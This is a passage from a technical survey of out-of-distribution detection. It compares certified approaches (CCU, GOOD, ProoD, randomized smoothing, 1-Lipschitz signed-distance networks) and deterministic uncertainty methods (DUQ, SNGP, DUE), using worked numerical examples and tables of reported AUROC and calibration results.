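Meinke and Hein guarantee low confidence far from the data by making every bump in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest bump in p_in. Far from the data, p_in therefore fades much faster than p_out, and the prediction approaches a uniform one whatever the network's output. In one dimension, suppose each density has a single bump at zero, with widths 1 and 2. At distance d, the ratio of p_in to p_out is 2·exp(−3d²/8). If there are ten classes and the network is always 100% confident, the final confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at d = 2 and 10.4%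 at d = 4. For any chosen margin, their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence stays within that margin of 1/K.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, obtained an asymptotic guarantee without density models. Their method, ProoD, adds a small ReLU discriminator network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. All the weights in the discriminator's output layer must be negative, and the values entering that layer are ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative. As an input moves outward along a ray, each of these values eventually grows at a constant rate or stays fixed. If at least one grows, the discriminator's score falls without limit and the probability of familiarity tends to 0. Linear growth makes ordinary ReLU networks overconfident, but in ProoD it lowers confidence.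 The proof does not cover rays on which none of the values grows, but Meinke and colleagues found no such ray in the cases they checked.

Neither proof bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network. Both have limited value for images because pixel values are bounded. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) note in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that low confidence at infinity therefore does not necessarily improve detection.

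### Low confidence throughout a ball

Testing a detector with attacks, which search for small changes that make an unfamiliar input look familiar, can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that none exists. Meinke and colleagues used stronger attacks to break two published defences, ACET and ATOM. Their retrained version of ACET distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.993, which fell to 0.046 when they attacked the house numbers. A certificate holds against every attack within its ball, including ones not yet invented.

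CCU's certificate uses the fact that moving an input by at most R changes its distance to the centre of any bump by at most R. Putting the least favourable distances into the two densities gives an upper bound on confidence throughout the ball of radius R around the input. In the one-dimensional example, with an input at d = 5 and a ball of radius 1, the calculation uses a distance of 4 for the familiar bump and 6 for the other, which gives a bound of 15.1%. The true maximum is lower, at 10.4%, because the two bumps have the same centre and the input is therefore always equally far from both.

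Meinke and Hein certified that CCU's confidence, with ten classes, could not exceed 11% anywhere inside balls around 200 images of random noise. They then attacked other detectors inside the same balls. One was outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from noise was 0.988 before the attack and 0 after it, while CCU's AUROC stayed at 1. CCU's accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary classifier.

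Noise is an easy case, and Gaussian mixtures describe photographs too crudely to give useful certificates around them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced GOOD, which certifies the classifier itself. Its balls use the ℓ∞ norm, so every pixel value can change by up to the radius at once. A radius of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

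GOOD relies on interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3. A neuron that doubles the first and subtracts the second then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer limits how far any logit can exceed any other. If there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 23%. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, one version of GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% within a radius of 0.01.

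The intervals can be much wider than the true ranges, because the calculation doesn't account for relationships between neurons. If two neurons both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the calculated interval is −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates with depth, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues also train the network for low confidence limits on unrelated images, drawn from a collection of 50 million.

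ProoD avoids most of this problem by certifying only its small discriminator. The classifier can be any network, because its confidence counts only in proportion to the probability of familiarity:

highest confidence in the ball ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × highest probability of familiarity in the ball.

With ten classes and a highest probability of 0.3, the final confidence cannot exceed 37%, even if the classifier is 100% confident.

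Used alone, however, the discriminator is a weak detector, with an AUROC of only 0.726 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant to its score, which raises its estimates of familiarity and makes detection depend more on the classifier. For CIFAR-10 they add 3, which multiplies the odds of familiarity by e³ ≈ 20. If the highest probability of familiarity in a ball was 10%, it becomes 69%, and the limit on confidence rises from 19% to 72%. The adjustment weakens the guarantee but improves detection of unaltered inputs.

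Both groups report a guaranteed AUROC, which is computed by replacing the confidence on each unfamiliar input with the certified limit for the ball around it and leaving the familiar inputs unchanged. A method without certificates gets 0. The table compares the guaranteed AUROC with the clean AUROC, which uses unaltered inputs. GOOD-100 applies the confidence limit to all the unrelated training images, and GOOD-80 applies it to the 80% for which the limit is already lowest.

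| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100 | MNIST digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| GOOD-100 | MNIST digits | Letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| GOOD-100 | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| GOOD-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.542 |
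| GOOD-80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.01 | 77.2% | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| ProoD | ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.575 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, which look very different, but nearly worthless for distinguishing digits from letters. On CIFAR-10, GOOD-100 has a better guarantee than GOOD-80 but a much lower clean AUROC. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to some supposedly unrelated training images that showed CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence on all of these images also lowered confidence on familiar ones.

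ProoD kept the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its guaranteed AUROC exceeded what ACET and ATOM retained under attack on three of four unfamiliar data sets. With CIFAR-100, however, ATOM retained an AUROC of 0.670 on attacked house numbers, while ProoD guaranteed only 0.197. ATOM's accuracy was only 68.3%, though, and a better attack might lower its AUROC. On the flowers, outlier exposure had the same clean AUROC as ProoD, 0.969, but attacks reduced it to 0.002. The attacks on ProoD came within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed values, so a more precise method of certification would raise those values only slightly.

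A guaranteed AUROC does not show how a detector would perform at a particular threshold. Franco and colleagues set thresholds that accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, then calculated an upper limit on the share of attacked unfamiliar images that could be accepted. The limit was 72% for GOOD and 100% for ProoD, so ProoD's certificates provided no guarantee at that threshold.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

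GOOD and ProoD calculate new intervals for each input rather than using a Lipschitz constant, and both need a collection of unrelated images for training. A known Lipschitz constant can provide certificates without these intervals or images.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a known Lipschitz bound, without changing its layers. The smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's probabilities over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. Two nearby inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages must be similar. Franco and colleagues show that each averaged probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ. With σ = 0.12, this is about 6.6, so moving the input a Euclidean distance of 0.03 can raise confidence by at most 20 percentage points.

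*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, describes a tighter bound. If p is a smoothed probability and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Within a distance r of an input with confidence p, confidence is therefore at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). For p = 30%, σ = 0.12 and r = 0.03, this gives 39%, compared with 50% from the simpler constant.

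Noise also makes images harder to classify. Franco and colleagues' method, DISTRO, therefore passes each noisy image through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. DISTRO also includes ProoD's discriminator. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95.5%, and its clean AUROC, averaged over several unfamiliar data sets, was 0.987. Its guaranteed AUROC for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 was 0.595, almost the same as ProoD's 0.596. That guarantee comes from the discriminator's intervals, not from smoothing.

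Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed AUROC for Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, which was 0.890 for DISTRO and 0.524 for ProoD. They caution against comparing these figures with the ℓ∞ ones. The figures do not guarantee performance at any fixed radius, because the radius varies from input to input and any radius above 0 counts. An input whose highest smoothed probability is 50% or less receives a score of 0, as if it were certainly unfamiliar, although an attacker might be able to raise the model's confidence on it. The Lipschitz bound still holds for such inputs, contrary to what Franco and colleagues say. Only their formula for the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), requires a probability above 50%. ATOM's guaranteed ℓ2 AUROC was 0.972 even though its certified accuracy under the same noise was 0%.

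Smoothing has further drawbacks. Franco and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each image through the network, and the resulting certificate still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

A network can instead have a known Lipschitz constant by design. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) uses such a network for one-class classification, which learns from familiar examples without labels or a collection of real outliers. The network is trained to approximate the signed distance function, which gives an input's distance to the boundary of the region that the familiar data occupy, with a positive sign inside the region and a negative sign outside. Moving an input by some distance changes this value by at most that distance,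 so the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Béthune and colleagues build the network from layers that cannot stretch distances and train it to give high scores to familiar examples and low scores to artificial ones. The artificial examples start as random noise, and the method alternates between moving them towards the network's current boundary and retraining the network. If the artificial examples fill the rest of the input space except for a thin gap around the familiar region, the best network approximates the signed distance to that region's boundary, up to a constant.

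A 1-Lipschitz detector's score gives the certificate without further calculation. If an input scores −0.8 and the detector accepts scores above 0, no change smaller than 0.8 can make the detector accept it. By contrast, Béthune and colleagues found that an ordinary network had a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,421 on simple two-dimensional data, so the same score could guarantee a radius of at most 0.0006.

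They tested the method by treating each of the ten classes in turn as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar, then averaging the results. Accuracy does not apply because the network does not assign classes. Their certified AUROC allows changes to both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so in that respect it is stricter than the guaranteed AUROC of GOOD and ProoD.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 (clean) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
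|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls also differ in shape. An ℓ2 radius of 0.14 allows a single pixel value to change by 0.14, but if all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only 0.0025. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 allows every value to change by 0.01 at once, four times as much.

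Attacks on familiar inputs matter because they can cause false alarms. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) found that some detectors resist attacks in one direction but not the other. It proposes a score based on the median over altered copies of the input, and tests it with attacks. *HALO* (2025) trains a classifier to resist attacks, then measures its robustness by attacking it. Such tests can cover stronger changes than current certificates do, but a better attack might still succeed.

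### Stability is not correctness

If the signed distance network wrongly gives an unfamiliar input a score of +0.8, the same certificate guarantees that every input within 0.8 of it is also scored as familiar. An upper Lipschitz bound proves that a score is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers. When a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction throughout the ball around that input.

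Béthune and colleagues' certificates are as valid for CIFAR-10 photographs as for MNIST, but the clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 is only 0.574. When they trained the network on cats and tested it on dogs, the AUROC was barely above 0.55. They attribute this to the limits of Euclidean distance between pixels.

The upper bound also limits how fast the score can fall near the data. If a familiar image scores +0.8, every input less than 0.8 away scores above 0, so the detector must accept it even if it is unfamiliar. A familiar and an unfamiliar input can both have a certified radius of r only if they are at least 2r apart. This is a mild restriction at the radii tested so far. Turning the handwritten 1 from the earlier example into a 7 moves it by 2.8, ten times the largest radius in the table. The poor results on photographs are therefore due more to the choice of distance than to the size of the certificates.

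A certificate can also hold while the detector misses nearly all outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep updating themselves with unlabelled data. Its certificates limit false alarms and the share of wrongly admitted points in the data that the detector learns from, rather than covering balls around inputs. In tests, an attacker moved each outlier towards the most similar familiar example. The certificates held in all 360 runs, and the share of wrongly admitted points never exceeded 0.8%, compared with more than 91% without the safeguard. But the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% with no attack to 4.1% when the attacker moved them halfway, and to 0.4% at three-quarters of the way.

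A Lipschitz bound can help guarantee detection of unfamiliar inputs if the network must also reconstruct its input. *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) proves such a result for variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. If the encoder gives a fox nearly the same code as a cat, a decoder with a small Lipschitz constant must rebuild something close to the cat. The large difference between the rebuilt image and the fox reveals the error.

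For example, suppose the fox is 10 units from the cat, the decoder rebuilds the cat to within 1 unit, and the decoder's Lipschitz constant is 2. If the two codes are 0.5 apart, this upper bound means the rebuilt images are at most 1 unit apart. By the triangle inequality, the rebuilt fox is at least 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 units from the original fox. A detector that flags either an unusual code or a large reconstruction error can therefore catch the fox even when feature collapse puts its code close to the cat's.

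The full theorem also uses a condition on the encoder that acts as a lower Lipschitz bound, and assumes that most unfamiliar inputs lie far from familiar ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are hard to determine, so the theorem gives conditions under which detection should work but does not certify a particular trained model. In their experiments, the best AUROC for a model trained on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 against house numbers, but only 0.62 against CIFAR-100, whose images are much more similar to those in CIFAR-10.

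### Errors in the certificates themselves

A certificate is reliable only if it is computed accurately. If power iteration stops early, it underestimates a layer's Lipschitz constant, which makes the certified radius too large. In the earlier example, one round gave 2.864 instead of 3. With a score of −0.8, the radius would be 0.279 instead of 0.267. The errors multiply across layers, so ten layers with the same relative error would inflate the radius by 59%. The larger radius might still be safe, because the product of the layers' constants often overstates the network's constant, but the proof would no longer hold.

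Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the true constant from above, such as Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. For the same matrix, the estimate is 3.162 before the first round, 3.009 after one and 3.0001 after two. Stopping early makes the certificate smaller than necessary but still valid.

Programming errors can do more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that a program meets its specification. The certifier computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, then checks each output of the network against them. The work exposed errors in the original code for GloRo, an earlier method for training and certifying classifiers. Brau and colleagues describe one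 demonstration in which GloRo's code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust to changes of length 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on a larger share of images.

Both certifiers deal with ordinary classification, but a detector based on a Lipschitz constant depends on the same calculation. Rounding is also a concern, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers use limited precision. Brau and colleagues cite LipNeXt, a large network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. It uses reduced precision to save computation during training, so the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

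Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use standard attention layers that have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a certifier has no such constant to compute unless designers modify the layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

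## The main methods and their authors' experiments

The best-known methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU, appeared in 2020 and 2021 and do not provide certificates. Each combines a constraint meant to preserve distances with an output that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. All four are deterministic uncertainty methods, which need only one network and one forward pass. The main alternative was the deep ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starts whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. Training and running an ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute as a single network. The scores below date from 2020 to 2022 and come from networks that are small by current standards.

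### DUQ: distance to class centroids

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaces the softmax layer with one stored point, or centroid, for each class. A learned matrix W_c maps the features h(x) to a vector of n numbers, and the score for class c depends on how far this vector lies from the centroid e_c:

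K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

The length scale σ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, the score is 0.78 if the average squared difference per coordinate is 0.005, 0.37 if it is 0.02, and 0.007 if it is 0.1. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its confidence. The scores don't have to sum to 1 as softmax probabilities do, so they can all be close to 0, which indicates that no known class fits.

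The training loss adds −ln K_c for the correct class to −ln(1 − K_c) for every other class. If the correct class scores 0.8 and two others score 0.1 each, the loss is 0.223 + 0.105 + 0.105 ≈ 0.43. Gradient descent updates only the network. Each centroid is a moving average of the vectors the network produces for its class's examples. In the image experiments, a batch with a typical number of examples from a class moves that class's centroid only 0.1% of the way towards the mean of the class's vectors in the batch. Earlier RBF networks were hard to train partly because their centroids were unstable, and these slow updates largely solve the problem. The centroids would still drift apart without limit, so training also penalises large weights.

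DUQ's constraint is a gradient penalty, which it adds to the loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the class scores changes as the input changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided because it discourages gradients both longer and shorter than 1. It equals 9λ for a gradient of length 2 and λ for a gradient of length 0. A one-sided penalty, λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1), would equal 3λ at length 2 and 0 at length 0, so it would permit a function whose output doesn't depend on its input.

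Even the two-sided penalty does not guarantee a lower Lipschitz bound. A function that returns its first input coordinate and ignores the second incurs no penalty, because its gradient has length 1 everywhere. The DUQ researchers acknowledge this gap and call their argument for the penalty speculative. The formula for K_c suggests a partial explanation of why the penalty helps. The score is flat at its centroid, so a training example that lies exactly on its own centroid and far from the others has a gradient near 0 and incurs a penalty of about λ. The penalty therefore opposes the loss, which pulls each class's examples onto one point. This may keep the features more varied, but it does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs stay separate from familiar ones.

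The researchers describe a task in which only the first of two coordinates affects the label and both are usually close to 0. Whether a network should react to the second coordinate depends on what it represents. The network should flag a value of 1,000 if the coordinate is a medical measurement, but can rightly ignore it if the coordinate is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so training on them cannot teach the network which response is correct.

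The researchers first tested DUQ on two moons, a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was confident only on the crescents. With a one-sided penalty or none, patches of high confidence extended well beyond the crescents. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because its members all separated them with nearly the same diagonal line.

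The benefit of the penalty on images depended on the data. In the first test, networks trained on images of clothing had to detect handwritten digits as unfamiliar. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network of the same design and 0.861 for an ensemble of five. DUQ without the penalty reached 0.948, so the centroid-based output accounted for most of the improvement. The strongest penalty lowered the score to 0.934.

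The penalty mattered much more when the familiar images were CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers. Without the penalty, DUQ's AUROC was 0.861, below the ordinary network's 0.906. With λ = 0.5, it rose to 0.927, close to the 0.933 of a five-network ensemble, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Both versions of DUQ used the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the penalty's effect better than a comparison that also changes the network. The researchers suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, which makes the network more likely to discard those differences.

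They chose λ for CIFAR-10 without using any unfamiliar images. For each candidate value, they measured how well the uncertainty score separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 images, then kept the value that separated them best. This matters in practice because developers may not have examples of unfamiliar inputs, such as medical scans of a disease that nobody has seen yet.

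The penalty slows training because it requires a gradient with respect to the input at every step. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 without it, compared with 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for an ensemble of five. After training, DUQ was only 25% slower than the ordinary network. The researchers also tried penalising the gradient of the features directly, which is closer to the theory, but they had to estimate it from random projections, and the noise spoiled the results on larger data sets. Networks with invertible layers worked on the two moons data set but achieved neither good accuracy nor good uncertainty estimates on images.

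DUQ has also proved hard to train with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues report that its loss did not converge on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, but attributes it to the gradient penalty, which it replaces with spectral normalization. However, Liu and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100 in 2020, reaching an accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network.

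Liu and colleagues also object that forcing a gradient of length 1 on a residual block x + g(x) can push g towards zero, so that the block returns its input unchanged. This objection applies only loosely to DUQ, which penalises the gradient of the whole network's summed class scores, not the gradients of individual blocks. DUQ is still used as a baseline, and Hofman and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark with its original length scale of 0.1 and penalty weight of 0.5. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* replaces DUQ's penalty with a feature extractor that has guaranteed bounds on its sensitivity.

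### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the output layer

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers of an ordinary network and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues introduced the method in their 2020 paper. Their 2022 paper revises it and adds experiments on ImageNet and bacterial DNA.

SNGP rescales a weight matrix only if its largest singular value exceeds a chosen bound c. With c = 6, it leaves a matrix unchanged if its largest singular value is 4, but multiplies it by 2/3 if that value is 9. Liu and colleagues treat c as a setting to tune, partly because dropout and batch normalization also change how much a layer stretches distances.

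The value of 6 that they used for images is too large for the proven lower bound on residual networks to apply. The proof requires a bound below 1 on g, the part that each block adds to its input. In their wide residual network, g contains two convolutions, so the product bound is 6 × 6 = 36 even before batch normalization.

#### Random features and the variance

An exact Gaussian process must invert a matrix with one row and one column for each training example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP avoids this by computing D random Fourier features,

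φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(A h(x) + b),

where A is a fixed matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and b is a fixed vector of random angles between 0 and 2π. Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024. The dot product φ(x) · φ(x′) then approximates the RBF kernel exp(−½‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²).

The approximation works because 2 cos(s) cos(t) = cos(s − t) + cos(s + t). Averaging over the random angles removes the second term, and averaging the first over the normal random numbers gives exactly the RBF kernel. With 1,024 features, the typical error in the similarity of two distant inputs is about 1/√1024 ≈ 0.03, so the approximate similarity fluctuates around zero instead of shrinking to zero. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the approximation closely followed an exact Gaussian process but added small ripples.

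Each logit is a weighted sum of the random features, β · φ(x), and the weights β are the only part of this layer that training changes. To obtain a variance, SNGP treats the trained weights as the centre of a Gaussian distribution over plausible weights, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. For two classes, the precision matrix of this distribution, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, is

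P = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

τ is the precision before any data is added, I is the identity matrix, and pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i. Each example raises the precision in the direction of its own random features. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a predicted probability of 50% and 0.0099 for 99%, so ambiguous examples raise the precision more than clear ones. SNGP computes P in a single pass through the training data, during the last training epoch.

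The variance of a new input's logit is φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹φ(x), which is large if φ(x) points in a direction that few training examples share. The final prediction applies the softmax function (or, with two classes, its two-class form) to

logit / √(1 + (π/8) × variance).

Dividing the logits by a larger number brings them closer together, which makes the probabilities more even. The 2020 version instead averaged the softmax probabilities over ten random samples from the distribution. Liu and colleagues later found that the two approaches perform similarly.

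#### One unfamiliar input, step by step

Suppose a two-class classifier has three random features instead of 1,024, and τ = 0.05. All 11,000 training examples of class A have φ = (1, 0, 0), and all 11,000 of class B have φ = (0, 1, 0). Training then gives weights of about (10, −10, 0), where a positive logit favours class A. The third weight stays at zero because the third feature is zero in every training example.

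The classifier is 99.995% confident about each training example, so p(1 − p) ≈ 0.0000454. Each class adds 11,000 × 0.0000454 ≈ 0.5 to the precision in its own direction. This raises the precision from 0.05 to 0.55 in the first two directions and leaves it at 0.05 in the third.

An unfamiliar input has features 1.6 units from those of class A and much farther from those of class B. Its similarity to class A is exp(−½ × 1.6²) ≈ 0.28 and its similarity to class B is about 0, so φ = (0.28, 0, 0.96).

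1. The logit is 10 × 0.28 = 2.8. Without the variance, the confidence in class A would be 94%.
2. The variance is 0.28²/0.55 + 0.96²/0.05 ≈ 0.14 + 18.43 ≈ 18.6. Almost all of it comes from the third direction, where there are no training data.
3. The divisor is √(1 + 0.393 × 18.6) ≈ 2.88.
4. The adjusted logit is 2.8/2.88 ≈ 0.97, which gives a confidence of 73%.

A training example from class A has a logit of 10 and a variance of only 1.8, so its confidence is 99.95%. If an input's features lie far from both classes, its random features φ are (0, 0, 1), its logit is zero and its confidence is 50%. But if feature collapse gave this unfamiliar input the same features as class A, φ would be (1, 0, 0) and its confidence would be 99.95%.

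How far the confidence falls also depends on the scale of the variance. With τ = 1, the variance in this example could not exceed 1 and the divisor could not exceed 1.18, so a logit of 2.8 would still give a confidence of at least 91%. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used held-out familiar data to set an equivalent scale, the kernel amplitude. They found that tuning it improved calibration but generally had little effect on OOD detection, because multiplying all the variances by the same number does not change their order.

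#### Each change on its own

Liu and colleagues tested variants with only one of the two changes and averaged each result over ten runs. The table gives their 2022 results. Their language task used BERT, a pre-trained language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 known types and flag any others. The DNA task used 10 known classes of bacteria and 60 unfamiliar ones. Higher AUROC and lower ECE are better.

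| Familiar data | Measure | Ordinary network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
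| Chatbot requests | AUROC, other requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA | AUROC, other bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet | ECE | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Chatbot requests | ECE | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process layer alone produced the whole improvement. On CIFAR-100, using spectral normalization as well raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.835 to 0.846, but results varied by about 0.02 between runs. SNGP also did worse than the ensemble at the harder task of distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Accuracy barely changed on any image data set. The ImageNet experiments measured accuracy and calibration but not OOD detection.

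The two changes complement each other much better on chatbot requests. Either change alone improved detection but worsened calibration, while both together gave the best AUROC of any single network and a low ECE. This supports spectral normalization as a practical technique, but it is little evidence about preserving distances throughout a network, because Liu and colleagues constrained only one dense layer near BERT's output. The theory also doesn't cover the DNA result, because that network had no residual connections. The best single-network AUROC on the DNA task was 0.672, which would leave many unknown bacteria undetected.

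The 2020 experiments had shown a stronger interaction on images. In them, Liu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), for which 1 is also perfect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, the AUPR was 0.835 for the ordinary network, 0.859 with spectral normalization, 0.887 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.905 with both.

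Calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images changed even more between the two papers. In the 2020 paper, the ECE was 0.178 with spectral normalization alone, 0.175 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.090 with both, so neither seemed to work without the other. In the 2022 paper, the figures were 0.150, 0.100 and 0.099. The later version computed its predictions differently and estimated the kernel amplitude, and either change might explain why the Gaussian process layer no longer needed spectral normalization.

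The choice of uncertainty score also affected the results. The 2022 table uses the highest softmax probability as its score. Replacing it with the Dempster-Shafer score, which depends on the overall size of the logits, raised SNGP's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers from 0.960 to 0.984. Adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process layer had lowered the same AUROC by only 0.004.

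Liu and colleagues also combined SNGP with AugMix, a technique that trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers to 0.976, but the variant without spectral normalization reached 0.978. They suggest that augmentation and spectral normalization have partly the same effect, because both shape the distances between features. Without augmentation, an ensemble of ten SNGP networks reached an AUROC of 0.967 and reduced the ECE on corrupted images to 0.042, compared with 0.092 for an ensemble of ordinary networks.

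SNGP's main practical advantage over an ensemble is speed. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, it took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

### DUE: inducing points and batch normalization

With a fixed number of random features, SNGP's variance can shrink even where there are no training data. Suppose every training example has a component of 0.03 in some direction. In a regression task, where the factor p(1 − p) does not appear, a thousand examples add 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 to the precision in that direction, and a million add 900. With τ = 1, the variance there falls from 0.53 to 0.001, although no example lies mainly in that direction.

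Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested SNGP and their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), on a one-dimensional regression task with a gap in the middle of the data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high when it was trained on a thousand examples, but with a million examples it was as low there as near the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap stayed high in both cases.

DUE approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a small set of artificial examples that stand in for the full training set. The points lie in feature space, and training adjusts their positions along with the rest of the network. With a single inducing point, the variance at a new input is

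1 − k²(1 − s),

where k is the input's similarity to the inducing point and s is the variance that remains at the point itself. More data can reduce s to nearly 0, but if k is 0 the variance is 1 however many examples there are. At a similarity of 0.28, it cannot fall below 0.92.

To classify an input, DUE draws 32 samples of the logits from the Gaussian process, averages their softmax probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as its uncertainty. The samples require no further passes through the feature extractor. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, giving 95.6% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for a thousand. DUE initially places the points at the centres of clusters in the features of a thousand training images. Training takes about 3% to 4% longer than for an ordinary network.

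#### Why the training objective favours collapse

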